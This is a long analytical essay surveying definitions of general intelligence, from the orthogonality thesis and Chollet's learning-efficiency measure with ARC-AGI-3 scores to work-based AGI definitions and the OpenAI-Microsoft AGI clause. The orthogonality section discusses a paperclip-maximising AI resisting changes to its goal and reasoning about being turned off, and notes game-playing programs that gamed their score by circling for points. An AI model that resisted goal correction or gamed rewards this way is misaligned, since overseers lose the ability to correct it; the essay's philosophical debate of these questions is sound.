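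"General" also has a narrower meaning here than it does for Legg and Hutter, because it requires success at many goals in one environment rather than success in many environments. A program that could reach any chess position you named might qualify, but an ordinary chess engine, which is built only to win, would not. The language-model agent works in a world far larger and less stable than the theorem assumes, so its successes are evidence, but not proof, that it can predict the effects of its actions.

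### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

Defining intelligence as skill at reaching goals seems to place no limit on which goals an intelligent system can have. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something the agent wants for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't store a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

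AIXI is a theoretical example of orthogonality, since it would pursue any reward it was given equally well. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* uses it to defend a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, and argues that agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible too. But the thesis doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely. In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Cooper (2022) complains that people often defend the modest claim that intelligent AI won't necessarily be friendly and then argue as if intelligence and motivation had almost no connection in practice.

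Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how arguments about AI danger use the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. As they reconstruct it, the standard argument combines this thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and concludes that such an AI could threaten humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true but that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about superintelligence it means the broad intelligence that people have, only more of it, while in the orthogonality thesis it means skill at reaching a given goal. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, so a mind better than ours at everything should be able to as well.

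Müller and Cannon argue that instrumental intelligence alone isn't enough to make a machine dangerous. A chess engine has a great deal of it and threatens nobody, because it considers only the board. To be dangerous, it would have to look beyond the game and work out, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. An adult playing a child can also look beyond the game, and may decide that it would be kinder to lose. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that could recognize that being turned off matters couldn't also recognize that some things matter more than winning.

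Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that a machine could consider changing its goal and decide against it. A machine that wants only paperclips would judge the change by how many paperclips would result, and changing its goal would normally mean fewer. It might switch to protecting ecosystems if a more powerful AI promised to maintain a mountain of paperclips in return and threatened to destroy every paperclip if it refused, but it would still be switching for the sake of paperclips. On this view, instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

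Häggström concedes that the answer could fail if three disputed philosophical claims are all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, doubts that even these claims would guarantee good behaviour. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. But they usually accept that a person could write excellent papers on ethics and be completely unmoved by them, and deny only that this person is making genuine moral judgements. A machine could likewise give perfect moral advice without acting on it.

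Dung also points to reinforcement learning, which can train systems to pursue almost any score. Some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles collecting points without playing the game as intended. Dung acknowledges that it is an open question whether developers could train the full range of human abilities with such arbitrary rewards. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested, partly from evidence about psychopaths, that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world may depend on each other. If so, an amoral superintelligence might be possible but hard to build.

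The replies answer the charge that the argument needs two meanings of "intelligence", because a machine can look far beyond its immediate task while still serving a fixed goal. They are less convincing as a defence of the definition. Häggström suggests that people's readiness to change their goals may be a sign of confusion about what they want, not of greater intelligence. This explanation works for the paperclip machine, which the thought experiment gives one clear goal, but an educated adult choosing a career has no such goal. Working out what is worth wanting takes thought, and some people do it much better than others, but an instrumental definition does not count this ability as intelligence.

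### What the definition excludes on purpose

Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers not to think of AI as "artificial consciousness" or "artificial human-ishness". They don't mind if others define intelligence differently, since their argument depends only on prediction and steering. Leaving out consciousness and human likeness makes sense for their purpose, because a machine that steered well towards a terrible outcome would be just as dangerous if it had no feelings and its thinking was nothing like a person's.

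These definitions leave out only part of moral understanding. A system that predicts people well has to know what they consider cruel or unfair, and the definitions count that knowledge as skill at prediction. They don't count caring about cruelty, or judging correctly whether something is cruel when most people are wrong. Someone choosing an AI to advise a court would want to know whether it does both.

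Another objection is that optimization power depends on having effects. If you disconnect a chess engine's screen, it can still calculate the same moves, but it can no longer steer a game towards checkmate. A person with complete paralysis may think as clearly as ever but be unable to affect anything. A defender could reply that nobody could observe such intelligence, as Legg and Hutter do about agents without goals, but being unobservable doesn't show that the intelligence is missing.

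We could instead ask what the mind would achieve if it could act, but we would have to choose its means. The same person would achieve far more with a large staff and a bank account than with a pencil, so Hanson's question about wealth comes up again. Counting prediction as intelligence helps, because the paralysed person can still anticipate what the doctor will do next. Bostrom's definition helps more because it includes planning and means-ends reasoning, which can happen entirely in thought. It can therefore count someone who works out a brilliant plan but cannot carry it out.

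## Is general intelligence the ability to learn new skills efficiently?

Most of the definitions so far ignore where a system's abilities come from, so ready-made answers earn as much credit as learned ones. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that this is a mistake and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills.

### How to buy a skill

For decades, AI researchers measured progress by choosing a task that takes intelligence in people, such as chess, and building a program to do it. The programs became excellent at their tasks but could do nothing else. Chollet thinks the researchers assumed that skill at a task shows general ability, which is true only of people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays well must have learned it, using abilities that also help with learning other things. But a program's developers can build in knowledge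 of the task or train the program on unlimited data. With enough of either, the program can reach any level of skill without gaining any ability to cope with something new.

Chollet also separates the process of intelligence from its product. A chess engine, for example, is a product of its programmers' intelligence. This is his answer to the old complaint that whenever a machine does something impressive, critics decide that it never took intelligence. In his view, no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of other tasks. By the same reasoning, a weather model trained on decades of measurements is a product, and any intelligence belongs to the training process or to the meteorologists.

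### The formula

Chollet's measure gives a system credit for the skill it reaches and for how far the task lies from what it was given, then divides by what it was given:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

- θ is the level of skill the system has to reach, and ω is how much the person doing the measuring values that skill.
- C is a course of practice that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability that its practice takes that course. A system that succeeds only half the time loses about half the credit.
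- GD, generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution that neither the system's starting state nor its practice supplies.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts practising.
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system receives during practice.

Chollet defines the last three with Kolmogorov complexity. Let Sol be the shortest program that does the task well enough, H(Sol) its length, and H(Sol | X) the length of the shortest program that produces Sol with the help of X. Then

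P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | starting system)] / H(Sol)

GD = H(Sol | starting system, practice solution) / H(Sol)

where the practice solution is the shortest program that would have got everything right during practice. E adds up how much closer to Sol each step of practice could have brought the system, and also divides by H(Sol). Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so a system that knows French verbs pays almost nothing for them when it learns chess.

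A solution that fits the practice examples can fail on new cases. Suppose a system sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero". That rule gets the next point wrong, because it is −0.1 and its label is "true". A longer program that stored the earlier points and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right. Chollet concludes that being ready for surprises can take a longer program, and that intelligence requires more than finding the simplest rule that fits the past.

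### Equal skill, unequal practice

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. Two learners each start with 200 of them, practice can supply another 300, and they have to work out the last 500 themselves. Each step of practice offers 30 bits that are relevant and new to the learner. The fast learner absorbs them all and finishes in 10 steps. The slow learner absorbs a tenth of them each time and needs 100 steps. Missed information counts again when it comes back, so the slow learner receives 3,000 bits in total. A third system needs no practice because its developers built in the whole solution.

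| | Fast learner | Slow learner | Pre-programmed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Experience (E) | 0.3 | 3 | 0 |
| Generalization difficulty (GD) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| GD / (P + E) | 1 | 0.16 | 0 |

All three systems do the task equally well, but the fast learner scores about six times as high as the slow one, and the pre-programmed system scores zero. A chess engine whose programmers wrote its strategy would score close to zero for the same reason.

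Like universal intelligence, this measure is uncomputable. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we intuitively mean by the word. Chollet himself says that many definitions may be valid and offers his own as a guide for research.

### A game without instructions

Chollet's paper came with a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The latest version consists of 135 short games, which the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit Chollet co-founded, describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

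The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. They can press up to five keys, press an undo key or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which shape the player controls or what counts as winning. The first level is easy and teaches the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

The designers avoid words, numbers and familiar pictures. They rely only on "Core Knowledge", the assumptions that some developmental psychologists think people are born with. These include the ideas that objects don't vanish, that some things pursue goals, and that one shape can be inside another.

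The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the AI takes *a* actions on a level, and roughly the median human who finished it took *h*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above 100%. Taking twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. The official test stops the AI at about five times as many, where the score would be around 4%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that computation between actions doesn't affect the score.

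Later levels are worth more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the marks and the last 5/15. An agent that plays the first three levels as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. One that finishes the whole game but takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. The second agent scores lower because the test penalizes extra actions heavily, though many people would say it had learned the game better.

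### From 0.5% to 100%

The best of four leading models scored 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, two newer models were still below 1%. Scores then rose very quickly:

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
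| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The standard-harness scores for November appear in two newsletters by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). ARC Prize lists the 97.7% result without naming the harness, which is presumably the adapted one.

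According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels with the adapted harness, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model works out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after AI could finish the games.

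Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished, so the claim that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. That isn't directly comparable with Astra's score on private games, especially as the foundation first described the public games as easier than the private ones, and ARC Prize later described them as harder than the set that Astra played. Still, Astra probably plays better than most of the testers did.

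Astra also costs more than human testers. Its cheapest run with the adapted harness cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they finished.

### Which system is the test measuring?

The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. After each move it discards the model's private reasoning and keeps only the visible notes. OpenAI found that the harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. The adapted harness uses the model provider's own memory features, which keep the private reasoning between moves and summarise a long history instead of cutting it off. When OpenAI made these two changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

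This explanation fits an odd result on the standard harness, where Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off but only 17.5% with reasoning set to low. Without private reasoning, the model may have reasoned in its visible notes, which the harness kept. On the adapted harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting.

ARC Prize had good reason to set a strict standard, because a harness can do work that the model is supposed to do itself. Researchers built one around a few of the public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the higher score is a clear case of skill that comes from built-in knowledge. ARC Prize's other reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, is that provider-specific settings make comparisons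 between models less fair.

But letting a model keep its own reasoning gives it no information about the games, and the human testers also remembered what they had been thinking. So 99.9% seems the fairer figure for a comparison with people. The 62.7% measures something narrower, including how well the model chooses what to write down. ARC Prize now reports both, though it still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

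Astra's scores of 99.9% and 62.7% belong to two different systems that use the same model in different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises comparisons between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% because those scores also came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, scores rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large increase in two months.

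### What a perfect score proves

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. But when it launched the test, it said that a full score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra came close to a full score. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed that the model built symbolic descriptions of the games, but thought the key question was how robust that ability is.

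The scores also call for caution because Chollet's formula includes a model's priors, which the test can't measure. The test does count the actions a model takes in a game, which are part of its experience. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on an earlier version, the model's reasoning matched numbers to the correct colours, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. The foundation concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train it on the solutions that pass a check. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes this kind of training harder but not impossible.

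*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%. This specialised system's score is close to those of the best general models on the standard harness, though they were tested on a different set of private games. If a system's makers prepared it for games of this kind, Chollet's formula would rate it as less intelligent than an unprepared model with the same score.

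Aguilera Briones raises the related worry that the ARC tests measure aptitude for one class of puzzle, not general intelligence. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception more than on planning. The foundation disagrees, because a hand-built strategy let a model succeed at one game with the same input. That shows the model could perceive that game well enough, but it doesn't show the same for the other games.

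### Adapting with too little knowledge

The AI researcher Pei Wang has long defined intelligence as the capacity to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system has limited memory and processing power, must respond promptly to problems that can arrive at any time, and may face a problem unlike any it has encountered. Wang treats these conditions as part of intelligence itself, so Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI would not count as intelligent, because it has unlimited computing power. An ordinary chess engine works under a time limit, but it would not count either, because it doesn't adapt.

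Wang's definition suits an educated adult, who is always short of time and information. It is less useful for comparing that adult with a language-model agent, because it has no scale. It also leaves out how capable a system is, so a young child can meet it by adapting constantly while being able to do very little.

Bennett, whose earlier definition favoured the rules that apply most widely, proposed in 2025 that we think of AGI as an artificial scientist. It would have to choose questions, plan experiments, learn what causes what, and decide when to stop exploring and use what it knows, all with limited data and energy. This demands much more than ARC-AGI-3, where the designers have already chosen the problem. It may also demand too much, since plenty of educated adults have never designed an experiment and few people would deny that they have general intelligence.

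### Is human intelligence general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) share Chollet's emphasis on learning but want to drop the word "general". They describe an AI that could learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and also learn useful tasks that people can't. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

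Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people only seem general because we don't notice what we can't do. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed, such as walking and recognising things. We call Magnus Carlsen brilliant at chess because we compare him with other people, but a cheap computer program can beat him. They also argue that a system with limited resources does better by specialising, and that the same AI should not both predict protein structures and fold laundry.

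LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, had already called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, meaning that with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything computable. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

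Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is a good reply to the point about Turing machines, which sets a very low standard. A laptop is approximately a Turing machine too, and nobody calls it generally intelligent for that reason. But their own standard is too high, because most possible problems have no pattern to learn, and failing at those is hardly a limitation. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is stronger than his theoretical argument because it describes something people have done far outside the conditions they evolved in.

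Chollet's position is between the two. He compares the mind to the body, which evolved for running on the savanna and can also swim across a lake or climb Everest, but would be useless on Venus. People can find a nearly shortest route through a set of points on a small map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. He concludes that human intelligence is general only to a degree and only over a certain range of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but "general" often describes things with a limited range, such as a general hospital, which treats many conditions but only in people.

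Goldfeder and colleagues' preference for speed raises a problem, because a system can learn quickly and still need a great deal of practice. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person within hours, but it played millions of games against itself to do so, which makes it a very inefficient learner by Chollet's measure. They also leave open which tasks are useful enough to count.

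### What efficient learning leaves out

Chollet's definition deliberately leaves out what a system already knows, because he regards skill as the product of intelligence. But anyone who depends on a system cares about that knowledge. An experienced midwife who takes months to learn a new computer system might score lower on a test of efficient learning than a clever student who has never seen a birth, but most people would want the midwife in an emergency.

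His formula also assumes that the system begins each task with only its built-in priors, although he says the framework could extend to lifelong learning. ARC-AGI-3 lets a player build on earlier levels within a game, but it doesn't test whether the player remembers a month later what it learned in one game. Astra could get full marks with the same kind of fixed weights that led to GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage.

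This definition also leaves out choosing what to learn. Chollet assumes that the system is motivated to become good at the task and doesn't try to explain why. The ARC Prize Foundation lists goal-setting among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, because players have to discover what counts as winning. But the prompt gives the model the goal of winning, and the designers have already decided what winning is. The test therefore doesn't cover choices such as whether to learn Portuguese or carpentry, where there is no preset win condition to discover.

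Finally, the ARC tests favour systems that start with human priors. Chollet thinks that a test has to assume some priors, and he chose human ones because we only know how to assess tasks that matter to people. He recommended against testing systems that start with more than these, which rules out every large language model. A machine with no built-in idea of an object would be at a disadvantage however well it learned. The tests also use only flat, coloured grids, so a machine that easily learned to solve puzzles in four dimensions, which people are practically unable to do, would get no credit for it.

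## Is it enough that a system can do the work people do?

Performance-based definitions reverse Chollet's priorities, because they count what a system can do and ignore how it became able to do it. By these definitions, the experienced midwife ranks above the clever student, and a program whose makers built in every skill ranks equal to one that learned the same skills.

### From conversation to employment

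Alan Turing made the best-known early proposal of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a version of a party game. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He didn't claim that the game defined thinking, and he allowed that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it played badly.

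Winning the game proves less about intelligence than one might have hoped. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran it with several programs in 2025. Questioners picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a certain kind of young person, but only 36% of the time without them. They picked GPT-4o 21% of the time and ELIZA 23% of the time. ELIZA is a 1960s program that mostly turns people's statements back into questions, and nobody thinks it is more intelligent than GPT-4o. Morris and colleagues conclude that the test often shows how easy people are to fool, but they keep Turing's larger idea of asking what a machine can do, not whether it thinks.

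In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested replacing Turing's test with an "employment test". A machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs that people do for pay, so researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson wanted a single system that people could teach to do any of the jobs, much as an employer trains a recruit, rather than thousands of separate programs. But researchers can't tell from the fraction alone whether the jobs are done by one teachable system or by many specialized programs.

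### "Most economically valuable work"

In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". One way to make this exact is to list every task in the economy. If vᵢ is the value of task i, and bᵢ is 1 when the system does the task better than people and 0 when it doesn't, the system is an AGI when

Σ vᵢbᵢ / Σ vᵢ > ½

The charter doesn't specify how to divide work into tasks, whether value means wages or prices, or which humans the system has to beat. It doesn't mention physical work either. OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which Morris and colleagues take as a sign that the company didn't mean to include such work.

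Surveys of AI researchers define "high-level machine intelligence" in different ways. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who ran a survey in 2012 and 2013, meant a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In later surveys, Katja Grace and colleagues meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Requiring every task is far stricter than requiring most professions, and the cost condition can also rule a system out. Astra, for example, would fail Grace's standard on the ARC-AGI-3 games because it costs far more than the human testers did.

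Even specialists struggle to think consistently about "all human work". In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers about when machines would be able to do it. The combined forecast from those asked about tasks gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047. Others were asked about occupations instead, and their combined forecast for every occupation was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The forecasts are now out of date, but a change of wording moved the date by 69 years, which is a reason to distrust any estimate of when AI will "do all the jobs".

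### A contract that depended on the word

For several years, a good deal of money depended on what counted as AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The announcement described an AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". The contract, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, defined AGI in plainer terms. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page document uses the charter's definition almost word for word.

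According to VentureBeat, OpenAI also said that its own six-member nonprofit board would determine when it had met the definition, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover an AGI. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI and Microsoft apparently tried to fix this by adding a profit threshold. In December 2024, The Information reported on an undisclosed agreement they had made the previous year. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as the charter's definition plus a condition that the systems must generate the maximum returns OpenAI's early investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. In the passage of the report quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), the condition is the *ability* to generate these profits. OpenAI was losing money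 and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, but under this wording it might not have had to earn the money first.

In October 2025 the companies changed the terms again, as part of a deal that left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Several things still depended on the result:

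- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its position as the only cloud company offering OpenAI's models to software developers, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's licence to the models and products themselves no longer depended on whether AGI had been reached. It ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI. The announcement gave no criteria for the panel to apply. In a joint statement that Microsoft published in February 2026, the companies said only that the definition and the process were unchanged.

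Two months later they removed most of what remained. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. The payments are 20% of revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. That is very likely right about the exclusivity and the payments, but the announcement doesn't mention the panel or the research methods. The day before the announcement, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated OpenAI's mission to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, but didn't define AGI.

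Under the original clause, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, and the charter's wording gave them no way to settle a dispute. An accountant can check a profit figure, but in Carnap's terms, a definition based on profit gains exactness and loses nearly all similarity to what people mean by intelligence.

### iPhones, barcodes and farm robots

Apple sells roughly $200 billion worth of iPhones a year, and its total profits from them passed $100 billion long ago, but nobody considers the phone intelligent. The charter's definition excludes the iPhone because it doesn't do its owner's job. The reported agreement excludes it too if profit was only an additional condition. But that condition could also exclude a generally intelligent system. If a system cured malaria and its makers gave the cure away, for example, it might never make a profit.

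Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a smaller test of the same type, in which an AI is given $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues like that this takes many steps in the real world, but they consider it narrower than the charter's definition and worry about training an AI to care only about profit. A single skill, such as betting on prediction markets, might also be enough to pass the test.

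A machine can also take over a job because people have changed the job. Telephone operators used to listen to a caller's request and connect the right wires. Dial telephones let a simple switch do this faster, because callers now supplied the number in a form the switch could use. Barcodes likewise identified products in a form supermarket tills could read. In both cases the machine outperformed people at work that no longer included the part requiring intelligence. An office could also rewrite its forms and procedures so that a quite limited program could process them. Nilsson's fraction would then rise even though the program was no more capable than before.

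You could answer this by testing machines only on jobs as people do them now. Marcus's proposed cooking test has this advantage, since the machine must be able to cook in an arbitrary kitchen, not one rebuilt around a robot. However, the definition then depends on how people happened to organise work in a particular year.

What counts as "most" and "valuable" also changes with the economy. Suppose an economy has only two kinds of work, clerical work worth $60 billion a year and care worth $40 billion, and a system outperforms people only at clerical work. That is 60% of the work by value, so the system counts as an AGI. Companies then install it everywhere, and competition cuts the price of clerical work by three quarters. If customers buy the same amount as before, clerical work is worth $15 billion out of $55 billion, or 27%, and the system no longer counts as an AGI. It would remain one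 only if the lower price led customers to buy more than about 2.7 times as much clerical work as before.

In 1800, most Americans worked on farms, so a robot that could plough, harvest and milk better than any farmhand would have outperformed people at most of the work in the United States. Today the same robot would be useful farm equipment, but it would outperform people at only a small share of the work.

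A defender of the charter could fix the list of tasks and their values at some date, as statisticians fix a basket of goods to measure inflation. A system would then not gain or lose the AGI label as tasks and values changed, but someone would still have to choose the date and decide whose values count. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a definition that makes this dependence on values part of the concept of intelligence. Attard-Frost defines intelligence, human or artificial, as "value-dependent cognitive performance", which people construct partly through how they choose to measure it.

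### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues try to keep the emphasis on performance without making everything depend on money or on one threshold. They grade a system by comparing it with adults who have the skill in question:

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
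| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. The language models of 2023 were already competent at short essays and simple programming, but Morris and colleagues called them "Emerging AGI" because they were weaker at most other tasks. Suleyman's idea of capable AI roughly matches Level 2 on this scale, and the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Level 4, so two people who disagree about whether a company has built AGI may only have different levels in mind.

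Six principles lie behind the scale:

1. Judge a system by its capabilities and not by the processes inside it.
2. Require both generality and performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGIs because they could do so many things. Morris and colleagues reply that a model that can't do them reliably doesn't qualify.
3. Include cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but don't require physical ones.
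4. Count what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it.
5. Test it on realistic tasks that people value, even if these are harder to grade than ordinary benchmarks. Value here includes artistic and social value.
6. Define stages along the way instead of a single finishing line.

They also separate capability from autonomy, which OpenAI's definition combines. Their second scale runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully independent agent. The owner of a very capable system could decide to use it only as a tool, and it would be odd if that decision made the system less intelligent. Aguilera Briones gives the framework high marks for stating exactly what part autonomy plays. He marks it down because it sets no procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, and because those choices remain tied to Google DeepMind, which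 also builds the systems.

The framework has no benchmark yet. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks a benchmark should include and how many a system must pass. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, which is well above "most". Burnell and colleagues present their list of ten faculties as a continuation of this work.

Because the comparison group changes with each task, even an educated adult would rank low. An excellent nurse would do well against other nurses, but she would be compared with translators on translation, accountants on tax returns, and chess players on chess. She would fall below the median on most of the list, which puts her at Level 1 with the ChatGPT of 2023. She would also fail OpenAI's definition, since no individual outperforms other people at most kinds of work. Only a workforce as a whole meets either standard. Such a standard is reasonable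 if you want to know when AI could replace the workforce, but it can't be what makes one person generally intelligent.

The weather model raises a different question about which tools the people in the comparison may use. The model is superhuman compared with forecasters who have a barometer and a pencil, but it may be slightly below average compared with forecasters who read its output and correct its known errors. Morris and colleagues think the choice of tools should depend on the task. A self-driving car, for example, should be compared with drivers who have modern safety equipment, because that is the realistic alternative.

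### Six grades of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, would replace the narrow and general columns with a graded scale, because they want to forecast what an AI agent will do to society. A specialist may disrupt one industry, while an agent that can do many unrelated tasks could displace workers in several and carry problems from one to another. They propose six grades:

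| Grade | What the agent can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | Nothing in any domain | – |
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo, which plays Go |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several different domains | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in most human cognitive domains | – |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | – |

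The chess engine belongs at G.1, and a program that had mastered many board games would reach G.2. This is clearly better than calling the car and the chess engine equally "narrow". But G.3 covers everything from a handful of domains to just under half of them, so ChatGPT-3.5 gets the same grade as a later model that can operate a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separate these two models on their other scales, which grade autonomy, the complexity of an agent's goals and its effect on its surroundings. The grades also depend on how you count domains. An agent that can draft contracts but can't question a witness has perhaps mastered law if law is one domain, but has mastered only a few domains if law is twenty.

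### What the work shows, and what it doesn't

Despite these problems, performance definitions have two large advantages over most of their rivals. The first is that people can check whether a system meets them. A client can tell whether a translation is good, whereas nobody can calculate universal intelligence. The second is that a real job is harder to cheat on than an exam, because it goes on for months and keeps producing cases that no syllabus covers.

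The other advantage of work-based definitions is that they track effects people care about. A machine can take a translator's clients even if it scores badly on working memory. Governments planning for unemployment need to know which jobs machines can do and at what price. Nilsson's fraction, despite its faults, comes closer to measuring this than g or a score in bits.

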